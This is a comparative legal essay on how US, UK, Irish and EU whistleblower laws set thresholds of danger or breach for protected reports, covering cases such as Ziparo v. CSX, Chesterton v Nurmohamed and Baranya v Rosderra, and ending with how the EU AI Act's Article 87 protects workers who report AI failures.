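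### What the regulator asks workers to report

The NRC asks for more reports than these decisions clearly protect. In its 1996 policy, which followed the controversy at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, the agency asks workers to raise any safety concern. That request is sensible because the agency would rather dismiss a weak report than miss a serious one. But a worker who follows the policy will not first ask whether her concern is definite, specific and ongoing, and judges, not the people who encouraged her to speak, would later decide her case.

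The NRC can investigate retaliation itself and act against the company, for example by suspending or revoking its licence. That may deter employers, but a worker who wants her job or wages back normally has to go through the Labor Department or the courts, where the test applies.

Some employers thought even this process was too generous. For a 1997 report on whistleblower protection, GAO, the audit office of Congress, interviewed nuclear industry officials representing 52 of the 110 nuclear generating units then operating in the country. The officials did not object to the law's policy, but some said the process consumed managers' time, interfered with effective management and often served to resolve issues "only marginally related to nuclear safety". GAO's selection included companies that had been involved in whistleblower cases, so these officials knew the process well and had an interest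 in narrowing it. Their complaint helps explain why a court might want a hazard link, but it does not show that the court in *American Nuclear Resources* drew the line in the right place, since radiation exposure is not a marginal safety issue.

### From reactor safety to shareholder fraud

The test later spread to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which does not concern physical danger. The Act protects employees of public companies who report mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, breaches of the securities regulator's rules, or breaches of federal laws against defrauding shareholders. In *Platone v. FLYi* (2006), the Administrative Review Board required a report to relate "definitively and specifically" to one of these subjects.

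Some limit makes sense, because almost any serious problem at a public company can eventually lower its share price, and without a limit a statute about fraud could become a general law on workplace complaints. But the nuclear test was a poor fit for Sarbanes-Oxley. The nuclear catch-all refers only to the "purposes" of two long Acts, so judges had to find a boundary for it. Sarbanes-Oxley already has a boundary in its list of subjects. It also states its own standard of belief, since it protects information about conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" to be one of the listed violations.

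The board dropped the test in *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), a case about falsified clinical-trial records, and returned to reasonable belief. Someone who discovers false trial data will probably describe the data, the patients and the people who altered the records. She may never mention investors, although she could reasonably think that a company selling research based on invented results is committing fraud. Under the nuclear test, her report would have to make the link to a listed subject definite, whereas under the reasonable-belief standard she only needs to have reasonably believed there was one.

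Workers must still show some link between their safety complaint and fraud. In *Nielsen v. AECOM* (2014), an employee who had complained about his company's fire-safety reviews lost in the Second Circuit because the connection between those reviews and shareholder fraud was too weak. Poor reviews could kill many people, but that is irrelevant under a statute about fraud. The Illinois court that dismissed a Sarbanes-Oxley claim based on worries about nuclear safety applied the same limit. A worker who reasonably but mistakenly believes the company committed fraud may still be protected, but a reasonable belief that something is unsafe is not enough on its own.

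Moberly studied early Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, most of which failed on legal grounds. They all came before both of the board's decisions, so *Platone* cannot have caused those defeats. The judges were already demanding very specific accounts of illegal conduct before the board adopted the test. The study also cannot show whether workers did better after *Sylvester*, but even a large improvement would not have helped Nielsen, because he had reported a danger under a law about fraud.

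## Railroads and aviation: hazards without a severity threshold

Under the *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)*, 49 U.S.C. § 20109, a railroad may not punish a worker who in good faith reports a "hazardous safety or security condition". The clause sets no minimum level of harm and doesn't require that anyone broke a law. It also has no equivalent of the "definitively and specifically" test from the nuclear cases.

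Congress passed the Act in 1970 and banned retaliation in 1980, but at first workers had to take their complaints through the railroad industry's mandatory dispute procedure. In 2007 Congress widened the protections and put the Labor Department in charge of enforcing them. A worker now complains to OSHA first and can sue in federal court if the department has not issued a final decision within 210 days.

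The same section protects other acts on stricter conditions:

| What the worker does | Belief required | Minimum danger |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a hazardous condition | Honest | None |
| Gives information to an investigation of a suspected breach of federal rail safety law | Honest and reasonable | None |
| Refuses to work, or to approve equipment for use, because of a hazard | Honest and reasonable | Imminent death or serious injury |

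A worker who refuses must also have no reasonable alternative, and must warn the railroad first where possible.

The second row is based on the words "reasonably believes", which govinfo's *Title 49—Transportation § 20109* includes in its clause on violations but not in its clause on hazards. Suppose a track worker is convinced, on poor grounds, that a stretch of line is dangerous and violates a federal rule. The Act protects her if she reports the danger to the railroad, but not if she tells investigators about the supposed violation. A nuclear plant worker would usually be better protected by citing a rule.

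### Pressure to falsify work records

Cody Ziparo was a conductor at the CSX railroad's yard in Watertown, New York. Conductors recorded each finished task on a tablet. Customers used the records to track their shipments, and CSX used them to measure productivity. Supervisors, called trainmasters, earned bonuses based on those productivity figures, but conductors did not. Around January 2016, two trainmasters, Jim Lacy and Ryan Van Blarcom, began pressing Ziparo to mark unfinished tasks as complete.

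Ziparo refused, and they threatened him with discipline. Christopher Pigula, the engineer who worked with him, testified that Ziparo became so distracted that he would "absent-mindedly walk past things". Both men said they repeatedly told the trainmasters that the pressure was making the yard unsafe. According to Pigula, Van Blarcom began driving an hour and 45 minutes to watch Ziparo move railcars for almost seven hours a day. In early May, after Lacy shouted at him and threatened to charge him with insubordination, Ziparo called the company's ethics hotline. He said the harassment had become a safety issue because employees were not focused on their work.

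On 9 June a train badly damaged a track switch that was in the wrong position. CSX's records showed that Ziparo had used it last and had not reset it. A train coming the other way could have run into parked railcars. CSX dismissed him on 15 July. It later found that his complaint about the trainmasters was true, and reprimanded them.

### What the court held in 2021

The trial judge ruled for CSX. He thought nobody could reasonably regard Ziparo's own stress as a hazardous condition, and he read the clause as covering only physical conditions within the railroad's control. The Second Circuit overturned that decision on both points in *Ziparo v. CSX Transp., Inc.* (2021).

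Judge Lynch held that a worker needs only an honest belief that the condition is hazardous. He noted that Congress had written reasonableness into neighbouring clauses but left it out of this one. He also thought the difference made practical sense, because a refusal to work can stop a train, whereas a railroad is free to ignore a mistaken report. The Act does not require the railroad to investigate. In his view, a report "imposes no meaningful costs on the railroad". That slightly understates the burden, since CSX interviewed at least four people about Ziparo's complaint, although the complaint turned out to be well founded.

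The clause does not contain the word "physical", and Lynch pointed out that adding it would leave workers unprotected when they report a supervisor who skipped safety checks or did them drunk, or a colleague who operated heavy machinery without training. Tiredness and stress can also be dangerous, which is why federal rules limit the hours of pilots, truck drivers and railroad crews.

Ziparo also argued that the false records were themselves dangerous, comparing himself to an air traffic controller who has to falsify the positions of planes. The court rejected this because there was no evidence that CSX used the tablet system to keep trains apart, and because Ziparo had not raised that fear when he complained. Good faith depends on what the worker believed at the time, so a safety argument he thinks of later does not help him.

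The court agreed with the Third Circuit that the clause covers only conditions that have some connection with work, and added that the railroad must be able to remedy them. A trial court in Montana had applied the second limit to a worker who reported that sleep apnoea unrelated to his job left him too tired to work safely. The Second Circuit likewise said that the Act would not protect a worker distracted by a turbulent personal life. Ziparo's distraction came from his supervisors, whom CSX could control.

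### Courts that read the clause more narrowly

Before 2021, every trial court in the Second Circuit that had considered the question required the worker's belief to be reasonable, as did some trial courts in Alabama and Wisconsin. The Second Circuit said these courts had taken the requirement from cases under other statutes, including *Nielsen*, the Sarbanes-Oxley case about fire-safety reviews, without noticing that those statutes contain the words "reasonably believes".

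The Eighth Circuit soon agreed with the Second Circuit. *Daniel Monohon v. BNSF Railway Company* (Wollman, 2021) concerned a track inspector who drove a pickup truck fitted with rail wheels. BNSF required seatbelts in these trucks but did not enforce the rule consistently. When supervisors repeated the rule, Monohon objected that a seatbelt could stop him from jumping clear of an approaching train, and BNSF dismissed him. A jury found in his favour, but the trial judge set the verdict aside because he thought Monohon's concern was unreasonable. The Eighth Circuit reversed the judge's decision for much the same reasons the Second Circuit gave in Ziparo's case.

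The belief standard matters even when the hazard is physical, as in Monohon's case. Seatbelts usually save lives, so a judge could easily find his objection unreasonable, although a jury heard the evidence and sided with him. Under an honest-belief standard, the judge does not have to weigh the danger of seatbelts against the danger of trains.

The two appeals courts did not have to decide whether a worker's motive matters, and they left the question open. Lynch remarked in passing that a worker must not report for "an improper purpose". The Congressional Research Service's *Courts Clarify Federal Railroad Safety Act Employee Protection* (2022) raises the case of a worker who reports a hazard he truly believes exists, but does so because he dislikes his supervisor. In 2017, Louisiana's supreme court interpreted the same words in a state environmental law and held that only the worker's honest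 belief mattered. The practical reason for that approach is that a defective switch is just as dangerous when the person who reports it has a grudge.

For public transport workers, the National Transit Systems Security Act (NTSSA), passed alongside the 2007 railroad amendments, protects "reporting a hazardous safety or security condition" without mentioning good faith. The Congressional Research Service points out that this appears to give a subway worker broader protection than a freight conductor has for the same report.

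### When a workplace dispute becomes a safety claim

Employers fear that a clause this broad will turn ordinary disputes into safety cases. Almost any quarrel with a manager is stressful, and stress can distract someone who works around trains. An employee who performs badly might also report a hazard to make dismissal harder.

In 2021 the Second Circuit said that if a worker's belief is unreasonable, that is some evidence that he did not really hold it. The court also said that the Act only bars a railroad from punishing a worker for the report, so the railroad can still fire him for incompetence. Finally, to prove that he was punished for the report, the worker needed some evidence of a retaliatory motive, and close timing alone was not enough.

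The Second Circuit has since withdrawn the third answer. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS*, a Sarbanes-Oxley case, that a whistleblower does not have to prove retaliatory intent. The railroad statute uses the same rules of proof, so when Ziparo's case returned, the Second Circuit overruled its earlier requirement that workers prove intent (*Ziparo v. CSX Transportation*, 2025). A worker may now be able to prove the link just by showing that the punishment came soon after the report. The objection is therefore stronger than in 2021, although the railroad can still win by proving that it would have punished the worker anyway.

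CSX had difficulty doing that. The trial judge had ruled for the company again in 2023, finding that the misaligned switch explained the dismissal. But CSX had dismissed only six of 17 other employees charged with similar violations. At the appeal hearing, CSX offered a different count, saying it had dismissed four of five conductors in 2016, and the judges said a jury should decide which period to compare. They also noted that Van Blarcom had presented the case against Ziparo at his disciplinary hearing.

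The company also argued that the trainmasters were hostile to Ziparo because he refused to falsify records, not because he complained about safety. The quarrel had begun over bonuses and paperwork, but Judge Sack replied that the refusals and the complaints were too closely connected to separate at that stage. If employers could split a complaint into protected and unprotected parts, he wrote, they could easily escape liability. He also held that informal remarks to a supervisor counted as reports, so a jury could treat the trainmasters' conduct before the hotline call as retaliation.

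That reasoning makes it easier to bring a workplace dispute under the Act, so some weak claims will get further. But Ziparo's own claim hardly supports the fear that employees will invent hazards. He and Pigula testified that they had raised safety concerns before Ziparo lost his job, and the hotline summary recorded the same concern.

The court sent the case to a jury more than nine years after the dismissal. According to Law360's *Ziparo v. CSX Transportation, Inc*, CSX asked the court in December 2025 to reconsider, arguing that the panel had wrongly overturned the circuit's precedent.

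A wider problem could arise if courts applied the honest-belief standard to refusals. In *Rookaird* (2018) the Ninth Circuit held that a worker who refuses to break a federal rail safety rule does not have to prove that the act would actually have broken one. The clause the worker relied on requires good faith but does not mention reasonableness. The Congressional Research Service observes that the two lines of cases together might protect a worker who stops a job because of an honest but foolish misreading of the rules. That would undo the balance Lynch described, in which a worker who stops a train needs better grounds than one who only reports a hazard.

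### Aviation's violation trigger

The aviation statute, section 42121 of the same title, protects workers only if their information relates to an alleged violation of an air-safety rule or standard, but the violation need not be serious. A missing signature on a maintenance record can be enough if a rule requires the signature.

Suppose an airline's managers pressed mechanics to falsify a productivity log that no aviation rule required. A mechanic who complained that the pressure was distracting his colleagues would have to identify a broken rule or standard to be protected. Ziparo's case suggests that a railroad worker could be protected for the same complaint without identifying one.

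In December 2020 Congress extended the statute to aircraft manufacturers, whose engineers may know about a design fault long before any airline does. To be protected, their reports must still concern an alleged violation. An engineer who thinks a design is dangerous even though it meets every standard is in the same position as the brake engineer under California's general whistleblower statute.

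The railroad and aviation laws use the same rules of proof because Congress applied the aviation rules to railroads. A commentary in the National Law Review therefore lists the aviation law, section 42121, among those affected by the 2025 *Ziparo* decision. The decision makes it easier to link a report to a punishment, but it does not add to the subjects an aviation worker can report.

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

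Aviation workers can also report safety problems without relying on whistleblower law. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others involved in flight operations can report anything they think affected safety, including their own mistakes. NASA keeps the reports confidential, except those about accidents and crimes, which it passes to the responsible authorities.

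The reporter's name and contact details go on a detachable strip. Analysts first read each report for hazards that need quick action and alert the FAA or another body that can deal with them. They can telephone the reporter if something is unclear. NASA removes identifying details and returns the strip, which the reporter keeps as proof of filing. The anonymized reports can then go into a database that researchers and airlines search for patterns.

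The FAA also does not use the reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it normally waives a fine or licence suspension for someone who filed a report within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the person must meet other conditions, such as having a clean recent record.

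This relief limits only what the regulator does to a reporter, so an employee dismissed by an airline must still rely on section 42121 or another law. The system is designed so that people can learn from many small reports. One pilot's confusion about a runway sign may mean little, but 30 similar reports suggest that the sign needs changing, and nobody has to know who wrote them. A retaliation case usually concerns one worker, whose identity and treatment are central to it.

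Confidentiality protects a worker who reports a hazard by keeping the employer from learning who made the report, but a worker who sues for retaliation has to prove that the employer knew. Jodi Asay, a former locomotive engineer at New Jersey Transit, said she had reported unsafe practices at a safety meeting after a fatal crash in 2016. Bloomberg Law's *NJ Transit Whistleblower Suit’s Dismissal Upheld by Third Cir* (2026) reports that she lost because she had too little evidence that the three employees involved in her dismissal knew about her safety complaint.

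## The United Kingdom and Ireland: danger to any individual

British law protects workers in every industry who report danger, much as the US railroad clause does in one industry. Parliament created this protection in the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*, which added rules on protected disclosures to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, the main employment statute for England, Wales and Scotland. Northern Ireland has separate legislation.

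Under section 43B of the 1996 Act, a report qualifies if the worker reasonably believes that making it is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of the following:

- a criminal offence
- a breach of a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to the health or safety "of any individual"
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of information about any of these

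The problem can be past, current or likely to happen. The Act has also expressly covered reports of sexual harassment since April 2026, according to Legal 500's *What The Government’s Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026).

The health and safety category has no severity threshold and does not require anyone to have broken a law. The brake engineer whose design passes every test could rely on it because fading brakes endanger drivers, and she would not have to estimate how many will die.

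A worker can also be mistaken and still be protected if the belief is reasonable. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), an employee reported what he believed was criminal incitement to religious hatred. No such offence existed at the time, but his report still qualified because his belief was reasonable. Lord Justice Underhill recounts the case in *Chesterton Global Ltd & Anor v Nurmohamed & Anor* (2017), the Court of Appeal's leading judgment on the public-interest test.

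### How likely the danger must be

The word "likely" in section 43B could limit the danger category. In *Mr S Deegan vs Globalgrange Ltd others*, an employment tribunal noted that an earlier appeal decision, *Kraus v Penna* (2004), had read "likely" as "probable". If a worker had to believe that a disaster would probably happen, the Act would exclude most such warnings.

But the category covers people who are likely to be endangered, and a person can be in danger without being likely to come to harm. If the dam engineer has measured a crack, the people living below the dam are in danger now, even though the dam will probably hold this year. On this reading she qualifies under British law, although she might not under the US federal clause. *Kraus* does not settle the point, because it concerned a suspected breach of a legal obligation. The word "likely" would matter more if she had found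 no crack and warned only that the owner might neglect the dam in future, because she would then have to believe that the neglect was probable.

### The worker with the buffing machine

The Act's breadth first caused trouble in the category for legal obligations. Mr M. Parkins started work for Sodexho in January 2000, and his job included using a buffing machine. He said he had no supervisor on site in the evenings and had to telephone one if anything went wrong. He complained that this breached his contract and health and safety law. Sodexho dismissed him in April, saying he had refused to take instructions.

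Parkins had not worked there long enough to bring an ordinary claim for unfair dismissal. Whistleblowers need no minimum period of service, and the usual cap on compensation does not apply to them. They can also ask for interim relief, a temporary order made before the full hearing. Parkins applied for it and lost. The tribunal thought a complaint about his own contract could not possibly fall within the Act, and ordered him to pay £500 in costs.

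In *Parkins v Sodexho Ltd* (2001), Judge Altman and his colleagues at the Employment Appeal Tribunal set that decision aside. They saw no reason to treat an obligation under an employment contract differently from any other legal obligation, and called the provision "very broadly drawn". They sent the case to a new tribunal, which still had to decide why Sodexho had dismissed Parkins.

They also said that such claims create difficulty because some employers take advantage of staff who are too new to have full rights, and some new staff present an ordinary dispute as whistleblowing to get around the service requirement. A broad definition makes it easier for staff to do this, but the service requirement gives them a reason to.

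### Why Parliament tested every category

The *Parkins* ruling meant that a worker could make a protected disclosure about any breach of their own contract. The government considered this contrary to the purpose of the 1998 Act. During debate on a bill in 2012, a member of Parliament proposed excluding contractual obligations owed only to the worker who complained.

Norman Lamb, the minister responsible, opposed that solution because a breach of one worker's contract sometimes affects the public too, so the exclusion would deny protection to some reports that deserved it. It would also still protect other personal complaints. He pointed out that Parkins could have presented his complaint as a matter of health and safety, and that other workers could do the same with minor safety breaches "of no interest to the wider public".

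Parliament therefore applied a public-interest test to all the categories, including danger, from 25 June 2013. It also changed the law on motive. Workers previously had to report in good faith, which British courts took to mean that their main purpose was to put the wrong right. A worker who reported a real danger mainly out of spite could lose all protection. Since 2013, such a worker has kept protection, but a tribunal can reduce their compensation by up to 25%. US courts have not yet settled whether railroad workers lose protection for reporting with a bad motive.

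### The estate agent's commission

The leading case on the public-interest test was about managers' pay. Mohamed Nurmohamed ran the Mayfair office of Chestertons, a London estate agency. In 2013 the company began to base much of its managers' commission on their offices' profits. Nurmohamed studied the internal accounts and found what he thought were false costs, including a charge for staff bonuses that nobody had received. He told a director that the company was misstating £2 million to £3 million of costs and liabilities, and that this reduced the earnings of more than 100 senior managers. Chestertons dismissed him that October.

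An employment tribunal found that he was mainly worried about his own income but also had the other managers in mind, and it decided that 100 people were enough to make the matter one of public interest. The company appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard three different interpretations of the test:

- Chestertons' lawyer argued that the report must serve people outside the workforce, however many employees it affects.
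- The charity Public Concern at Work argued that it was enough for the report to serve one person besides the worker who made it. This would let workers know in advance whether the law protected them.
- Nurmohamed's lawyer argued that tribunals should look at all the circumstances.

Underhill rejected the charity's rule with an example. Under that rule, if a company miscalculated one employee's holiday pay, his complaint would be unprotected until the company hired a second person with the same problem. Underhill thought that a personal interest does not become a public one just because a colleague shares it.

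By the same logic, 200 colleagues should make no difference either, and he admitted that he had first been inclined to agree with the company. He decided against an absolute rule because Parliament had left "public interest" undefined and the worker needs only a reasonable belief. Numbers alone might occasionally be enough, but tribunals should be cautious. He endorsed four factors that Nurmohamed's lawyer had suggested:

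- how many people's interests the report serves
- how important those interests are, and how badly the wrongdoing affects them
- the nature of the wrongdoing, including whether it was deliberate
- who the alleged wrongdoer is, with large or prominent organisations more likely to concern the public

Nurmohamed also won on appeal. He had alleged that a prominent business deliberately misstated large sums, so his case did not depend on the number of managers affected.

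The judges also held that Nurmohamed had to believe his report was in the public interest when he made it, but that a worker may later justify that belief with reasons he had not thought of at the time.

### Whose interest the report serves

When a British tribunal applies the public-interest test, it considers who stands to benefit from the report, not what kind of danger it describes, so the test does not require a link to a specific hazard. A worker who complains about a loose stair rail may struggle to show a public interest if only she uses the stairs, even though a fall could kill her. If customers use them too, she should have little difficulty, although the hazard is the same. In a similar example, Chestertons' own lawyer said that a report that hospital doctors work excessive hours can be in the public interest because tired doctors endanger patients.

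Severity still matters, because a tribunal weighs the importance of the interests at stake, but no single factor has a required minimum. A lesser danger can qualify if it affects enough people, and a danger to one person might qualify if it is severe or somebody created it deliberately.

Stephenson Harwood's *The UK Government's New Consultation On Whistleblowing* (2026) records complaints that the test is vague and leaves workers and employers uncertain. The charity in Nurmohamed's case had raised the same worry, and Lord Justice Beatson replied that certainty "can be a chimera". The uncertainty probably does limited harm to safety reports, because most serious dangers threaten somebody besides the person who reports them. The test is mainly a problem for people who complain about their own pay, duties or health. The government considers the test rarely disputed in practice, according to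 the National Law Review's *UK Government Publishes Consultations on Whistleblowing and Employment Status*.

### Stricter conditions for wider disclosure

A report that qualifies under section 43B is protected only if the worker makes it through a recognised channel. The conditions become stricter as the information travels further from the employer. The *Employment Rights Act 1996* has six routes in sections 43C to 43H, including one for legal advice, which has almost no conditions, and one for certain reports to ministers. The other four show how the conditions increase:

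| Route | Must the worker reasonably believe the information is substantially true? | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Employer (43C) | No | None |
| Regulator or other "prescribed person" (43F) | Yes | The matter falls within that body's remit |
| Wider disclosure (43G) | Yes | No personal gain; disclosure is reasonable; the worker has already told the employer or regulator, or has a recognised reason for not doing so, such as fear of retaliation |
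| Wider disclosure of an exceptionally serious failure (43H) | Yes | No personal gain; disclosure is reasonable; the failure is "exceptionally serious" |

Only section 43H has a severity threshold, and it works differently from the 50-death threshold in California's frontier AI law. If the brake engineer goes straight to a newspaper and a tribunal decides that the defect is not exceptionally serious, she may lose protection for that disclosure. She would have been protected if she had given the same facts to her employer. The section has no numerical rule for counting victims, so she could cite the total number she expects from all the crashes.

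Section 43H still carries a risk for a worker, because under its wording the failure must actually be exceptionally serious, and her reasonable belief that it is would not be enough. A worker who wants to be safe will therefore report internally first, even when the managers who receive the report are the people most likely to punish her.

The obvious alternative is to report to a regulator, but the "substantially true" condition can be a problem for someone with incomplete evidence. An engineer who has seen one alarming test result may reasonably think it points to a danger without yet being confident that the result is right. The government is considering whether to drop the condition for reports to regulators, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Regime* (2026). Howard Kennedy's *Whistleblowing* (2026) warns that this could encourage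 speculative allegations and give regulators more work. That risk is real, but regulators are better placed than a lone employee to check a doubtful test result.

### The butcher's pain

Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014 used a list of wrongdoing much like the British one. By then the Irish parliament could see the problems *Parkins* had caused, and it chose roughly the solution Lamb had rejected. It excluded obligations under the worker's own contract from the category for legal obligations and did not add a public-interest test. The category for danger to "any individual" had no exclusion for personal complaints.

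The case of Tibor Baranya, a Hungarian butcher who had worked at a Rosderra meat plant since 2000, exposed the gap. He left in June 2015 under an agreement with the company, but his plans fell through and he returned in July. His job was "scoring" carcasses, which he said hurt him. On 15 September he told his supervisor he was in pain and wanted a different role. Rosderra dismissed him three days later, saying he had walked off the production line without waiting for an answer.

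Like Parkins, Baranya had a problem with length of service. An ordinary unfair-dismissal claim required a year's continuous employment, and the company could argue that his employment had begun again in July. A whistleblower needed no minimum period, so Baranya argued that his words to the supervisor were a protected disclosure.

The Labour Court, which hears employment appeals, called them "an expression of grievance". It relied on an official code of practice from 2015, under which complaints about a worker's own duties or working conditions could not be protected disclosures. The High Court upheld its decision.

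In the Supreme Court of Ireland's *Tibor Baranya v Rosderra Irish Meats Group Ltd* (2021), Mr Justice Hogan found that the code was wrong because the Act did not distinguish between grievances and disclosures. Legal-Island's *Baranya v Irish Meats Group Ltd 2021* explains that even the category for legal obligations excluded only duties that came from the contract, so a worker could still report that the employer had broken a statute, even if the breach affected nobody else. Hogan reasoned that if that category could cover purely personal complaints, so could the one for health and safety.

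The Supreme Court did not rule that Baranya had won, but sent the case back because the Labour Court had never established what he told his supervisor. Baranya said he had reported that the work was causing his pain, while Rosderra said he had mentioned only the pain. The difference could decide the case, since a worker who says only that he is in pain may not have disclosed any danger at work.

Mr Justice Charleton agreed with the result but doubted that the law was sensible. He thought most people would picture a whistleblower as someone acting for the public. Three weeks later, the Law Society of Ireland quoted him at length in a letter to the minister, *proposed amendments to the Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2021). The society wanted the next bill to make clear when a complaint was only a personal grievance.

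The government was already drafting that bill to bring Irish law into line with the EU's whistleblowing directive. An outline from earlier in 2021 would have excluded "interpersonal conflicts" with another worker, according to the law firm Beauchamps. That exclusion would not have affected Baranya, whose complaint was about his work, not a colleague. The Protected Disclosures (Amendment) Act 2022 went further by also excluding complaints to or about the employer that concern the worker exclusively.

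Under the amended law, Baranya's complaint would probably fail if only he was in pain, but it could still qualify if he reported that the pace of the line was injuring several butchers. The Irish wording is therefore close to the rule that Underhill rejected in Nurmohamed's case, under which one other affected person is enough. It has the weakness he identified, since protection can depend on whether a colleague happens to have the same injury. For safety reports, though, that weakness seems tolerable, because a second injured butcher, unlike a second person with the wrong holiday pay, is evidence that the work is dangerous. An Irish worker also has less to judge before speaking, because she does not have to consider the public interest.

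### Reports to the financial regulator

According to Akin's *UK Whistleblowing Update* (2026), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, received 333 new whistleblower reports between April and June 2026 and closed 395. It took "significant action to manage harm" in 14% of the closed cases, or about 55. Such action includes enforcement and restrictions on what a firm may do.

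A report can be accurate and useful without leading to such strong measures, so the other 86% were not necessarily worthless, and their share does not show that the law is too broad. The FCA also receives reports whether or not they would qualify under section 43B, and its figures do not separate the two groups. The figures also do not include how many of the workers suffered retaliation or went to a tribunal. Measuring the effect of the definition would require comparing similar reports under a broader and a narrower law.

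The FCA's figures suggest that new rules change what people report. In summer 2023 the regulator introduced the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Allegations about it appeared in 13.2% of reports in the year to March 2024, 35.4% two years later and almost 60% in the latest quarter. Some workers might have reported the same conduct under another name before 2023, but the trend still supports Helen Toner's point that whistleblower protection depends on other rules.

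### The 2026 consultation

In July 2025 the government published *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain*, a review it had commissioned from Grant Thornton. The suggestions collected in *Appendices A to K* range from clarifying the public-interest test to abolishing it. On 12 October 2026 the government opened a consultation. It proposes to keep the test, which it considers an important safeguard, but may publish fuller guidance.

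The government also wants to know whether the list of wrongdoing covers new risks from AI, including risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure, according to Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026). A worker who reasonably believes that an AI system endangers people can already use the danger category, even if no AI rule exists. The gap is harms that break no law and endanger neither anyone's health nor the environment. An AI system that exposed a payment network to a long shutdown might cause such a harm, although a worker could often identify a breach of some existing duty.

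The consultation closes on 8 January 2027, and the government expects to respond later that year, according to Littler Mendelson's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026).

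## The European Union: breaches of listed laws

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) protects people who report breaches of EU law on the subjects it lists. It does not generally protect reports of dangers that involve no such breach. The Directive takes effect through laws that each of the 27 member states must pass. Those laws may protect more reports than the Directive requires, but not fewer.

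The Directive's protection is broad in most other respects. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and people who have left. A worker can report to a public authority without telling her employer first. If she shows that she reported and then suffered a detriment at work, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify its decision. Workers cannot waive these rights by contract, so an agreement like the one OpenAI put to its departing staff could not remove a former employee's protection for reporting a breach.

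### What counts as a breach

The Directive covers three groups of breaches:

- breaches of the EU laws named in an annex, in ten areas: public procurement, financial services and money laundering, product safety, transport safety, the environment, nuclear safety, food and animal welfare, public health, consumer protection, and privacy and network security
- breaches that affect the EU's own finances
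- breaches of the rules of the EU's internal market, including those on competition, state aid and corporate tax

This list does not include safety at work, so it would not have helped Tibor Baranya, the Irish butcher, though a colleague who reported contaminated meat could have relied on it.

The definition of a breach also includes conduct that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the listed rules, even if it is not strictly illegal. If the brake engineer's company had tuned the brakes to pass the test while knowing they would fail on a mountain road, she could argue that it had defeated the purpose of the safety rules. Her case would be weaker if the people who wrote the test had never thought about long descents, because the company would not have got around the rules.

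The worker can report a reasonable suspicion of a breach, an attempt to conceal one, or a breach that has not happened yet. A future breach must be "very likely to occur", a stricter test than "likely" in British law.

When she reported, she must also have had reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and that it fell within the Directive's scope. She therefore keeps her protection if she makes a reasonable mistake about which laws are on the list. The Directive does not make protection depend on her motive, but the Whistleblowing International Network's *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* reports that the Commission's 2024 review of national laws found states that had done so.

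### When danger matters

Danger can affect whether a worker may go public with a report. Under Article 15, she must normally have reported to an authority first and waited, usually for three months, without seeing appropriate action. She can skip this step if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because the damage would be irreversible. She can also skip it if she has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach.

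A reasonable belief in the danger is enough, unlike under the British rule for exceptionally serious failures. But the danger must come from a breach, so Article 15 does not protect an engineer who tells a newspaper about a lawful danger, however imminent.

### How the AI Act fits in

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans some uses of AI and places duties on companies that build or use it. Article 87, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act.

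Article 87 has no severity threshold. Since August, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. An employee who reports that a chatbot doesn't do this has the same protection as one who reports that her company never checked whether its model could help build a weapon.

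Protection under Article 87 began on 2 August 2026. On the same day, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the largest AI developers, started enforcing the Act together with national authorities. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) had amended the Act. It did not change Article 87 or the August date, but it changed what there is to report. It postponed most duties for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against it.

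Suppose an employee finds that her company trained its recruitment software, a high-risk system, on data that does not meet the Act's quality standards. Those standards do not bind the company until December 2027. She could argue that a breach is very likely to occur once they apply, but the company can answer that it has a year to fix the problem. The delay does not make the software any fairer to applicants, but she may have to rely on another law, such as the rules on personal data.

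The connection between the two laws is also hard to see from the Directive. Its consolidated text of 30 December 2024 names six acts that had amended it, and the AI Act is not one of them, so a worker who checks the Directive's list may conclude that it does not cover AI. She would also bring any claim under her own country's law, which may have copied the list before the AI Act existed. She might have to persuade the court to treat the Act as included, though Article 87 gives her a strong argument.

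### A systemic risk that nobody assessed

An employee in Paris might discover that nobody assessed whether the general-purpose AI model her company released this autumn could help someone make a biological weapon. The model carries "systemic risk", the Act's term for the possible large-scale harms of the most capable models.

Article 55 of the Act requires the company to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so she can report its failure to do this as a breach. She does not have to show that the model would help anyone, or estimate how many people could die. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a similar example, in which an employee reports such a model's inadequate protection against cyberattacks, which also breaches Article 55.

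Now suppose the company did assess the risk. It ran suitable tests, added safeguards and recorded why it thought them sufficient. The employee has read the same results and believes the model is still dangerous. If the company met every duty, the Directive does not protect her report, even if she is right about the danger.

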